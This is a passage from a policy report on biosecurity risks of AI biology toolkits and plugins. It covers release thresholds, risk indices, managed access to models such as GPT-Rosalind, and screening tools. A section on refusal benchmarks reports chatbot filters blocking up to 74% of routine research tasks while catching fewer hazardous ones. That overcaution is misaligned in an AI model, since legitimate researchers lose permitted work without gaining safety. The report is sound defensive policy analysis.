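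Peppin and colleagues also stressed that information is only an early step. A person still needs materials, a suitable laboratory and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They knew of no case of anyone misusing a biological AI tool to cause real harm, and they found these tools often brittle even on their intended tasks.

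Some of the authors worked at Cohere and Mistral AI, which publish open-weight models, so they had a stake in the question. But they also wrote that dismissing the risk "would be irresponsible", and they wanted researchers to pay more attention to specialised biological tools, which toolkits now make easier to use.

Later evidence has weakened the part of their case that concerns work on computers. Novices with chatbots have since done much better on computer-based biology problems than novices with only the internet, although a laboratory trial found no clear gain. Agents also beat most specialists in the ABC-Bench tests, but SecureBio's account of those tests, *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, adds that the agents had more mixed results on tasks that needed biological creativity and could not automate the whole process. Biological models have also improved. Bettelheim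 and Owens mention a Stanford team that reported in August 2026 that it had designed a synthetic virus with generative AI. That result is stronger evidence of what specialists can do than of what novices can do.

The laboratory obstacles have changed less. Peppin and colleagues found no experiments on how AI agents might misuse automated laboratories. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn ordinary-language requests into molecular biology experiments. A user of such a laboratory needs less practical skill, but people built and configured AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no cells or animals, and did not test whether novices could do dangerous work.

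Specialists still disagree about how much protection these obstacles give. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that abilities once limited to state programmes are increasingly available to others, partly because DNA synthesis is cheaper and laboratories are more automated. But *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (MIT Technology Review, 2026), a Japanese article on AI and biological weapons, reports that quite a few scientists consider current safeguards sufficient.

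If the sceptics are right about laboratories, a toolkit makes little difference to most of the people who worry the public. A novice without a laboratory cannot use the files it produces, and a well-funded state programme can already hire people to run the software. A toolkit would make the most difference to people who have laboratory training and access but cannot program, like the biologists who lost marks for coding errors in Liu and colleagues' tests. It removes one of the few obstacles this group still faces, though it does not make the group larger. Nearly all of these people are legitimate scientists, and they also have the most to gain from a free toolkit.

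## How developers decide when a release is a concern

A developer's threshold of concern is the point at which it restricts, delays or withdraws a release. Some developers publish their thresholds, but others never state one, so outsiders have to infer it from what those developers hold back. Thresholds also differ in what triggers them.

A capability threshold depends on what the complete system can do, wherever its parts came from. An uplift threshold depends on how much the release adds to what people could do without it. An event threshold depends on new information, such as a report of misuse or a finding that a tool can do something its developer didn't expect.

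The same release can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a novice completes a worrying task 5% of the time with the tools available in 2021, 60% of the time with a current chatbot, and 65% of the time with that chatbot and a new toolkit. A developer with a capability threshold of 50% should already be worried, but mostly about the chatbot, which exceeds the threshold without the toolkit. A developer who restricts anything that adds 10 percentage points would publish the toolkit, because it adds only 5. If that developer measured from 2021 instead, the chatbot and toolkit together would add 60 points, well over the limit. A threshold based on reported events would not apply, because nobody has reported any yet.

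### What the published biology thresholds measure

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks with biology thresholds for their general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two, High and Critical. Under it, the company does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5* safety document.

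OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A Tier 1 model offers little more help than a search engine does, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat or, if connected to tools and equipment, could complete the whole technical process without human intervention.

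Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, sets one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. An AI system crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. It crosses the threshold for new weapons if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's baseline for comparison is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

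Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a critical level, at which a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale." In April the company added a lower "tracked" level for significant but not severe harm. Its baseline is a world without generative AI.

All three companies therefore measure uplift from a fixed point in the past. A fixed baseline helps them detect risk that builds up over many small releases. But because the baseline doesn't change as public tools improve, an uplift threshold works much like a capability threshold. Developers can use it to determine that a system has become dangerous, but not whether publishing one more component would add to the risk. For that, a toolkit publisher also needs a comparison with current tools.

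None of these thresholds contains a number that outsiders could check. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Numbers would make it harder for a company to rationalize going past a threshold, but only if they measured the relevant risk. For example, a limit based on scores for ordinary computing tasks would be precise but reveal little about misuse.

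### From a threat model to a launch decision

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed account of how it reaches a decision. *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), which it wrote with Isomorphic Labs and published on July 16, lists four steps for models such as Gemini: threat modelling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring. AI News (2026) describes what they involve. The company first works out who is most likely to attempt misuse and what currently stops them. It then uses expert testers and randomised trials to judge whether Gemini could help someone overcome those obstacles. Its safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests and running classifiers that flag risky activity as it happens. After launch, staff search the logs for subtler misuse.

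The safety framework turns this into a sequence of decisions:

1. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, the company tests it against the threat scenarios, with suitable tools and extra computing time.
2. If the results reach an alert threshold, which should go off before the model reaches the critical level, internal and external experts assess how close it is.
3. The company adds safeguards and tries to defeat them.
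4. It assesses the risk that remains. For a model at the critical level, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough.
5. An internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that the company would not launch a model at a critical level without appropriate mitigations (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*). She said in July that no model had reached that level.

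At the last step, Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can do. If a competitor's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, the company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. The framework therefore first compares the model with a world without generative AI, but may end the review by comparing it with rival models. That is sensible for a single release, but it allows one careless company to lower the standard for everyone else.

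The company also makes this judgement internally. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomes the new lower level but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Similarly, at OpenAI, a group of the company's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs.

When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI sometimes assumes that a model has crossed a threshold. In *ChatGPT agent*, it wrote that it would treat the launch as High capability in biology despite having no definitive evidence. The agent could browse the web, run code in a terminal and reach outside data through connectors. OpenAI later treated GPT-5 the same way. A toolkit publisher could adopt this rule for a package it hasn't been able to test properly, although the rule works best for a hosted product, because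 the developer can relax the safeguards later if the tests are reassuring.

### Scoring tools instead of drawing a line

NVIDIA uses scores to decide how senior the person approving a product must be. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes scoring a model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy from 1 to 5, with the highest score becoming the model's overall score. Healthcare and molecule discovery each score 3. For autonomy, a plain hosted endpoint scores 1, an autonomous agent with human oversight scores 4, and an agent that acts without the user's approval scores 5.

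By these rules, a structure-prediction model for drug research would score 3 if offered through a hosted endpoint. Engineers would have to document its test results and safeguards, but no senior manager would have to approve it. If an autonomous agent ran the same model under human oversight, the score would rise to 4 and the head of the business unit would need to approve it. A score of 5 requires approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee.

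Raising the score for an agent fits the concern that agents and biological tools are riskier together. But because only the highest score counts, an agent that looks up protein names gets the same 4 as one that designs new proteins. Simkin and colleagues do describe a more detailed assessment, which scores each hazard out of 64:

*risk = likelihood × severity × observability*

Each factor is scored up to 4. Severity combines how long a harm lasts with how quickly it begins, and has no separate term for the number of people harmed. This definition works poorly for rare catastrophes, which are worrying mainly because of their scale, though it may suit comparisons between ordinary product faults.

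The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in September 2025, scores tools from many developers. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains the method. The researchers defined eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and laboratory automation. They found 1,131 tools, of which 890 came from the literature, 196 from experts and 45 from targeted searches. (The previous section's figure of 1,107 comes from an article with a slightly different count.) They judged that 367 might have frontier capabilities and picked 57 of those for full assessment, aiming to cover a variety of tasks and designs.

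RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives each of 57 tools a composite score based on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability. Thirteen tools scored Red, the highest level, and 15 scored Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up.

| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
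| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

Eight of the 13 Red tools (more than 60%) were open source. These percentages describe a group that the researchers chose for its advanced capabilities, so they don't mean that a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous; the 13 Red tools make up about 1% of the 1,131 tools. A Red score also doesn't mean that anyone has misused the tool.

The Index combines capability with availability, so a tool's score can depend partly on how easily people can get it. This is useful for a government deciding where to look first, but a developer deciding whether to publish a tool needs to assess the two separately, because publishing would change the tool's availability.

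### Whether these methods cover a toolkit with no model

None of these methods takes a package of instructions and connectors as its main unit of review. OpenAI's governance framework covers frontier models. Google DeepMind reviews a new model before its first release, and a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities. Publishing a folder of skills triggers neither process. NVIDIA's document covers model files, containers, hosted endpoints and AI systems built into larger products such as robots. NVIDIA's skills, released about ten months after that document took effect, fit none of these types. The company may have reviewed them in some other way, but it has not published a review.

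The frameworks cover toolkits indirectly, through tests of the chatbots that use them. Google DeepMind says its evaluations seek to include appropriate scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around a model. OpenAI treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound, because better scaffolding may later reveal more capability. A published toolkit is scaffolding, so by OpenAI's reasoning it could take a model beyond its tested level.

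Anthropic's wording comes closest to covering a toolkit, because its thresholds apply to "AI systems," and a chatbot with a toolkit is one. But Anthropic's safeguards are mostly controls on its own models. Anthropic also recommends that developers argue that using their products or stealing their model weights won't make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument doesn't cover someone who downloads a public skill and gives it to another company's chatbot.

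| Method | What sets it off in biology | Compared with | Covers a toolkit with no model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices; more for experts or automated work | Tools available in 2021, for novices | Only through tests of its own models |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic training, or a substitute for rare specialists | Best AI models of 2023, for the specialist threshold | Arguably as part of an AI system, but not once copied elsewhere |
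| Google DeepMind | Help that adds severe or significant harm | No generative AI, then other public models | Only through tests of its own models |
| NVIDIA | Highest score for use, capability or autonomy | No baseline | Not among its product types |
| Global Risk Index | Composite score for capability, maturity and availability | No baseline | Scores individual tools |

Zakaria warns that fixed categories miss risks at their boundaries, and that the risk changes when someone connects a biological tool to general-purpose AI. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center likewise describes AI and biology as a stack of individually useful layers that become risky when combined.

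Even a careful publisher would struggle to use the Index. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not name the 57 tools, so the author of a skill cannot check whether the model the skill calls scored Red. There is good reason to withhold the names, since a public list would also direct people to the tools of greatest concern. RAND is building an observatory to track new tools and will share detailed assessments only with trusted government users. It also plans a calculator that will estimate risk from the model characteristics and release plans that developers enter. A version for toolkits would need to account for which models a package calls, how hard those models were to use before, and which chatbots can run the package.

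### OpenAI's split between a model and a plugin

OpenAI's working threshold is clearer from its April launch than from its frameworks. The company restricted GPT-Rosalind but not the Life Sciences Research plugin, in practice treating a specially trained model differently from the tools around it.

OpenAI has explained why it restricts access, but not why the plugin needed no restriction. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* presents trusted access as a way to keep safety, security and accountability controls "appropriate for advanced biological capabilities." The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* rates the updated model as High in biology but below Critical. OpenAI released the plugin widely to help researchers, but it has not said whether anyone tested it for misuse or what a future plugin would have to do for OpenAI to restrict it.

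The High rating alone can't explain the split, because OpenAI also treated GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent as High and released both to ordinary customers, with safeguards. The restriction probably has more to do with the specialised training or how the model handles biological requests. OpenAI says that outside biology GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gets the same safety training as GPT-5.5, which leaves open whether its safety training within biology differs. If approved scientists receive answers that the public model would refuse, OpenAI has a clear reason to check who they are. Commercial motives could also explain the arrangement, since a free plugin attracts people to Codex and OpenAI can charge more for a restricted model.

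OpenAI's release of the free plugin can reasonably be defended because the plugin mostly retrieves public information, although OpenAI's safeguards don't apply when its skills are used with an open-weight chatbot. OpenAI could have strengthened this defence by publishing a test of its general model with and without the plugin. It has already tested a model together with other software, since it ran one of GPT-Rosalind's launch evaluations in the Codex app and reported the best of ten attempts.

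OpenAI probably made the right decision for a plugin that mainly looks things up. But a rule based on whether a release is a model or a plugin would give the wrong answer for both a plugin that guides an agent through a difficult design workflow and a narrow model that does nothing worrying. The tasks a component enables are a better guide than whether it contains trained parameters.

### Three test cases

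A plugin that only searches public databases for protein names, published structures and research articles mainly adds convenience, since capable agents can already query many of these databases. It is not one of the design or planning tools that most concern the Frontier Model Forum. The chatbot could still cross a capability threshold if it is dangerous on its own, but withholding the plugin would do almost nothing to reduce that danger.

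The publisher should release the plugin after a short check that every source is public and that the skills contain only search instructions. It should also give users a way to report problems, because these could change the decision to release. For example, a database might post sensitive records by mistake, and the plugin would make them easier to find.

Suppose a publisher approved version 1 of a plugin because it only searched public data, and version 2 adds a model that designs enzymes for laundry detergent. Version 2 needs a new release decision, though the publisher may think of it as an update, because the plugin can now produce new designs as well as find existing information. Google DeepMind's rule for later versions of a model offers a workable test. The company repeats its full assessment if a version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine its earlier reasons for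 thinking the risk acceptable. Version 2 meets that test because the reason for approving version 1 no longer holds.

If the model in version 2 was already public, the publisher has added only the packaging, but if the model is new, its whole effect counts. Google DeepMind used this kind of uplift test in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024). After consulting outside experts, it concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially increase risk compared with other readily available structure-prediction tools.

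The comparison should cover everything the model can do, since a model advertised for designing detergent proteins may be able to design many others. The publisher should hold back the generative part until it has tested that full range with strong agents, including an open-weight one, but it can keep the search skills public. If the model turns out to design only a narrow range of proteins, or to be no better than what people already have, the case for restricting it is weak.

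The hardest case is an unchanged plugin used with a much stronger chatbot, because the publisher has done nothing new. Suppose the plugin now guides a four-stage workflow. The chatbot available at launch completes the workflow 5% of the time unaided and 10% with the plugin. Its successor completes it 40% of the time unaided and 75% with the plugin, and the chatbot after that reaches 90% and 95%.

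| Chatbot | Without the plugin | With the plugin | Added by the plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Successor | 40% | 75% | 35 points |
| Third model | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

The plugin makes the most difference in the middle row, even though the system is most capable in the bottom row. These figures are invented, but Li and colleagues' results also suggested that mid-level models may gain the most from skills. A publisher who tested the plugin only at launch would have missed the period when it made the most difference. By the time the third model appears, withdrawing the plugin would achieve little, and any remaining concern is about the chatbot itself.

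Capability ratings can rise quickly from one model to the next. In cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a new model, after rating earlier models only High. OpenAI has a procedure for responding to that finding because the model is its own. People who have published skills that the model can run have no such procedure, and they may not hear about the finding in time to respond.

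The chatbot's developer is in the best position to act because it has the new model before anyone else and can test it with a selection of popular toolkits before launch. According to AI News, DeepMind acknowledges that pairing Gemini with biology models, agents and outside databases will make it more capable in biology, and plans more work on evaluating agents. But a chatbot developer can't test every combination, and a small company that publishes an open-weight model may not test any. Toolkit publishers should therefore also retest their most powerful packages on a fixed schedule, or whenever a new model passes an agreed score on a general benchmark.

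### Who has to decide

Under current law, the publisher of a package that contains no model usually decides alone whether its release is a concern. The European Union's AI Act places its most demanding safety duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that define this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. A folder of instructions involves no training, so it does not trigger this presumption. The Act also excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, an exclusion that could cover some of the biological models that toolkits call.

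California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI uses its governance framework to meet this requirement, and defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, with a material contribution from a model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

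These laws cover OpenAI because it develops a very large model, but they don't require a separate assessment of its plugin. They don't cover a university laboratory or small firm that publishes only skills. The laws largely require companies to describe and follow their own procedures, so they also miss whatever those procedures leave out. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of 12 companies, notes that emerging legislation increasingly builds companies' safety frameworks into its reporting requirements. If a company's framework never mentions toolkits, a regulator checking whether the company followed it will find nothing wrong.

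Computing power is also a poor guide to risk for specialised biology models because, as Zakaria points out, developers can build many of them with modest resources. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 calculations, a thousandth of the general limit. That rule, which would not have covered a package containing no model, ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

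American biosecurity policy applies at a later stage, when someone buys DNA. The November 2026 screening rules cover federally funded buyers and their suppliers, not people who publish software. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* quotes the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which warned that AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors" in biology, but that warning doesn't require publishers to test anything.

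Most current proposals would not change what toolkit publishers have to do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios in July that the United States should have a standards body for frontier AI, funded by industry, staffed by technical experts and answerable to the government. According to AI News, the company also supports a federal safety framework for frontier AI, mandatory DNA screening and a bill on standards for biological data. A standards body could do more than the other proposals if it wrote a test for toolkits and specified who must run it. A sensible rule would make publishers responsible for changes to their packages and chatbot developers responsible for new models. It would exempt simple search tools, because otherwise hundreds of small academic projects would have to fill in forms for no benefit.

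Liability would make a publisher pay for harm after it happens. Its supporters can argue that the publisher knows the package best and would have a reason to test it, and that lawmakers would not have to define a toolkit in advance. US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to let people sue AI developers under product liability law. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That should protect a university group that posts free skills, but a company that gives away a plugin to attract customers has a weaker claim to the exemption.

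Liability is better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to a rare catastrophe. A victim would have to connect the damage to one package, even though the criminal had also used a chatbot, a biological model, a laboratory and perhaps a DNA supplier. Even a large company could not pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't give publishers enough reason to be careful. Liability could also discourage universities from publishing useful tools whose risks are tiny. It would do more good if courts asked whether the publisher had run a reasonable test before release, but there is no agreed test for toolkits yet.

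## Access controls and their limits

A developer that considers it risky to release a tool can still offer it to some people. Under managed access, what users may do depends on the tool's risk and how well they can show they are legitimate. Biologists already accept this for some data. Users of GISAID, an international database of virus genomes, must register with an institutional email address, and researchers who want human genome data usually have to meet strict criteria.

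### NTI's framework

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) applies the same idea to biological AI models. Carter and Butchello wrote it for NTI, which published it in January, and drew on interviews with people who build, fund or study these tools. Under the framework, the checks on a user depend on the model's risk level and on whether the user wants to download the model or only query a hosted version.

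| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or DNA sequences, not validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs new versions of a carrier used in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
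| 4, high | Trained on data about dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

A model may belong at a higher level if its developer trained it on new experimental data, if it can design molecules very unlike those in nature, or if it works across a wide range of organisms. Carter and Butchello offer these criteria as a starting point for developers who can't get a full risk assessment from specialists.

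From level 2 upwards, hosted use of a model requires the same checks as downloading a model one level lower. Hosted use needs fewer checks because the host can monitor how people use the model and refuse requests, whereas someone who downloads the full model can remove its safeguards and pass on copies. Hosting also helps people who lack the hardware or technical skill to run a model themselves, so it can widen access while reducing risk.

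A developer can also release only part of a toolkit. The code alone lets other scientists examine the method. The code and training data together let a skilled user train an equivalent model, so withholding the trained model then restricts access only if training is very expensive.

The framework covers tools trained on biological data and workflows that include them, so a folder of skills has no risk level of its own. A cautious publisher could rate the folder at least as risky as the riskiest model it calls.

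### From request to approval

Suppose a company hosts a model that designs enzymes for laundry detergent. The company places the model at level 3 because laboratory tests have confirmed some of its designs and it can also design many other proteins. Anyone can download the skill with an agent's instructions for using the model, but the model's server accepts only requests that carry an approved user's key.

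A chemist at a four-person firm in Porto wants an enzyme that removes grass stains at 20°C. For hosted use at level 3, the company needs to know who the chemist is and whether the firm has a legitimate interest in the tool. An automated check confirms the chemist's email address and phone number but not the employer, because the firm uses an ordinary webmail account. Someone at the company reads the firm's website, asks the chemist about the project and issues a key.

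For a month, the chemist's agent sends about 40 requests a day. Then it sends 30,000 in one weekend, and the company pauses the account and asks the chemist why usage jumped. The chemist says the firm is comparing variants of one promising enzyme. The log is consistent with this, so the company restores access.

Later, the firm asks to download the model so that its designs stay private. The company now requires a reason as well as proof of identity. It confirms the chemist's identity on a video call, finds a conference talk the chemist gave on enzymes, and accepts privacy as a valid reason. It supplies the model under a licence that forbids sharing. For a level 4 model, it would also have asked for evidence of a specific project, such as a grant or confirmation from a colleague.

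These checks make a false application harder, but they can't establish what an applicant intends. A patient impostor could build a website and describe a plausible project. After the download, the licence depends on the user keeping to its terms. Carter and Butchello accept that access decisions rest on good-faith judgement. They also note that DNA suppliers go further with their riskiest orders, often asking for a biosafety officer's signature.

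### Refusals and monitoring by the chatbot provider

The provider of a closed chatbot can train the model to decline harmful requests, and can also run a separate filter that blocks them before the model answers. Both safeguards apply whichever toolkit the user has installed, because the conversation still goes through the provider.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these safeguards distinguish ordinary research from dangerous requests. Specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published studies, including one that resembled early work on an antivenom, and 46 fictional requests that concealed a hazard. The team ran every task three times on each of 16 combinations of model and harness.

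A good safeguard would refuse few routine tasks and most hazardous ones. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Filters caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%.

Wintermute and colleagues think the safeguards react mainly to alarming words, many of which are common in medical research. Combinations that refused more of the routine tasks also refused more of the hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. The strict combinations were therefore more cautious about both kinds of task, but not much better at telling them apart.

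If 10,000 researchers each submitted a task like the routine ones, the most permissive combination would turn away about 700 of them and the strictest about 7,400. Long tasks are especially likely to fail because a single refusal can end them. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of a mistaken refusal, the agent gets through all ten without one only about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

The refusal rates don't apply to biology in general, because the routine tasks often contained words that sound dangerous. A question about myoglobin is much less likely to set off a filter. Wintermute and colleagues also say that some developers might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. The team came largely from biotechnology companies, which have an interest in fewer refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one member, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, as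 saying of AI for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration."

*RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models, argues that refusal rates rank models wrongly on biological research questions. It leaves open whether strict filters prevent meaningful uplift or mainly hinder research.

Better judgement might reduce both kinds of error. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to assess a task's risk instead of doing the task, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. The improvement is small, and the filters blocked so many requests that few cases were left to test.

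Providers can also monitor accounts for patterns across many requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic's five disrupted cases show that this sometimes works. But providers can't monitor or refuse requests that someone makes to an open-weight chatbot running on a private computer.

### Trusted access to GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI uses managed access for GPT-Rosalind, though the model is a specialised chatbot and not one of the biological models that NTI had in mind. OpenAI judges applicants on the principles of beneficial use, sound governance and controlled access.

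OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the preview period, explains what each principle requires. For beneficial use, an organisation must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit. For governance, it needs a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person accountable for safety. For controlled access, it must limit the model to people with an approved need, remove their access promptly when the need ends, and protect their accounts. The person applying must also show government identification.

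OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the current process for getting access. An authorised member verifies the organisation and describes the research and intended use. If OpenAI approves the application, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and activates access. Approval for one university laboratory does not extend to the whole university.

Approved organisations get one of two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as analysing data, reviewing literature and planning experiments. Research is for "frontier biological work." Although Research is the more advanced tier, OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, which makes sense because Research users have passed an additional review. NTI's framework makes a similar trade-off, with fewer checks on people whose use a host can monitor.

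On September 11, 2026, OpenAI ended the research preview and made GPT-Rosalind generally available to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from October 5. It promised that all eligible organisations would continue to get the latest Rosalind models. But according to its help page, GPT-6 Rosalind Research is available only to a limited set of organisations approved for the Research tier. Discovery customers get the older 5.5 model.

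#### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on May 29 to give defenders access to GPT-Rosalind. It sponsors developers who are building tools for tasks such as early outbreak detection, and has also given trusted access to selected US government and allied partners. One partner, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, works on faster vaccine development. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying whether AI can help its scientists choose better candidates for medical countermeasures, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model for protein engineering.

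OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* requires applicants for sponsorship to describe their project, how they will use the model responsibly, and how they will control access to it. Successful applicants can use the model's API for free. OpenAI gives priority to teams with a clear plan to share their results for public benefit. The programme therefore restricts the model while encouraging people to publish what they make with it. This is sensible for an outbreak forecast, but a powerful design tool would need another risk assessment.

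The programme weakens the argument that defenders need open tools, since a vaccine developer can get the model without OpenAI releasing it to everyone. It is less useful to a small public-health laboratory that has never heard of it or can't spare anyone to write a proposal.

#### The institution's own settings

OpenAI approves organisations and relies on them to choose suitable users. An administrator at a company with an Enterprise account can leave the model off for ordinary staff and turn it on for a named group. GPT-6 Rosalind Research is switched off for the first two weeks so administrators can decide who should have it. OpenAI forbids approved organisations to share credentials or offer the model to outsiders through their own products.

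These settings help guard against accidents and curious colleagues, but they depend on careful administration. OpenAI warns that one role can still grant a permission that another has switched off, so someone in two groups may have unintended access. A trusted employee with bad intentions would also pass most of the checks. NTI's framework emphasizes checking each individual more, which would help with some of these cases but take much longer at a company with thousands of scientists.

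OpenAI's launch and application pages don't show how many applicants it has rejected or how many users it has cut off, so outsiders can't judge how strict its access system is. The system doesn't cover OpenAI's free plugins, and installing one doesn't give access to GPT-Rosalind.

### Limits on a hosted biological model

The host of a biological model can count requests, screen what users send, and question or block anyone whose use looks unusual. Carter and Butchello say that even just monitoring the number of requests can help, but that many of the more advanced methods are underdeveloped.

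A host and a chatbot provider also see different parts of the same job. In the myoglobin example, the company that runs OpenFold3 receives a protein sequence and an alignment, while the chatbot provider sees the student's question and the agent's plan. A sequence can be hard to interpret without the question, which may itself sound harmless and reveal little about the sequence. Both companies could therefore miss a problem unless they have a lawful way to compare warnings.

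### Checking the plan before anyone carries it out

*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) proposes a check between the chatbot and the DNA supplier. When an agent plans an edit to a human genome, the open-source program, released in August, examines what DNA the plan would insert, where it would go, the type of edit, whether children could inherit the change, and how large the change is. It then allows the plan, flags it for human review, or refuses it, and records the decision.

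A DNA supplier can't make these judgements, because an order shows the sequence but not where someone will insert it. The location can matter a great deal, as in some early gene-therapy trials where patients developed leukaemia after the inserted DNA activated a nearby gene. BioFirewall is therefore partly a patient-safety tool, and it leaves the screening of pathogen sequences to DNA suppliers.

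BioFirewall refused none of the 288 legitimate plans in its test. When a test finds no errors in *n* independent cases, the highest error rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is:

*upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

The limit is about 1% if the 288 plans are independent, but Ali and colleagues produced them from only three templates. If plans from the same template tend to pass or fail together, the test has only three independent cases, and the limit rises to 63%. The result is encouraging, but it can't show that BioFirewall would rarely obstruct real researchers, whose plans are much more varied.

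The evidence on catching harmful plans is also limited. In a test with harmless stand-ins for dangerous sequences, a classifier detected 72% of the stand-ins (95% interval 43% to 89%) and wrongly flagged about 1.1% of benign sequences. The downloadable screen does not include this classifier. Ali and colleagues have not tested the whole route from a user's request to a DNA order, or tried the system in a working laboratory.

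Whoever controls the agent's environment decides whether to use BioFirewall. A cloud laboratory could require every plan to pass the check before its robots start work, but someone running an agent at home could leave it out. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, a July 2026 RAND study by Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, found that checks inside individual tools are not enough against today's agents.

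### Who pays for managed access

Managed access is expensive for the organisation that provides it. Carter and Butchello list cloud computing, legal work on licences, software maintenance and staff to verify users, but they don't estimate a total. The US national laboratories they interviewed were confident that they had the computers, lawyers and staff to manage access. Smaller organisations were more worried about hosting and legal fees.

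The Institute for Progress's figures for vetting DNA customers suggest that checking 1,000 applicants would cost about $14,000 by hand or $1,200 with AI assistance. Video calls and project reviews would add to that. The developer would also have to pay for computing for as long as people used the model, whereas a developer who posts the model on a public site can leave that cost to users.

University researchers also have a career reason to choose the public site. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who serves on promotion and tenure committees, praises NTI's framework but thinks it overlooks academic incentives. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), he says it took years to persuade these committees to value open-source software, and that most still would not treat a managed release as a meaningful contribution. A young researcher could therefore do extra work to restrict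 a model and get less credit for it.

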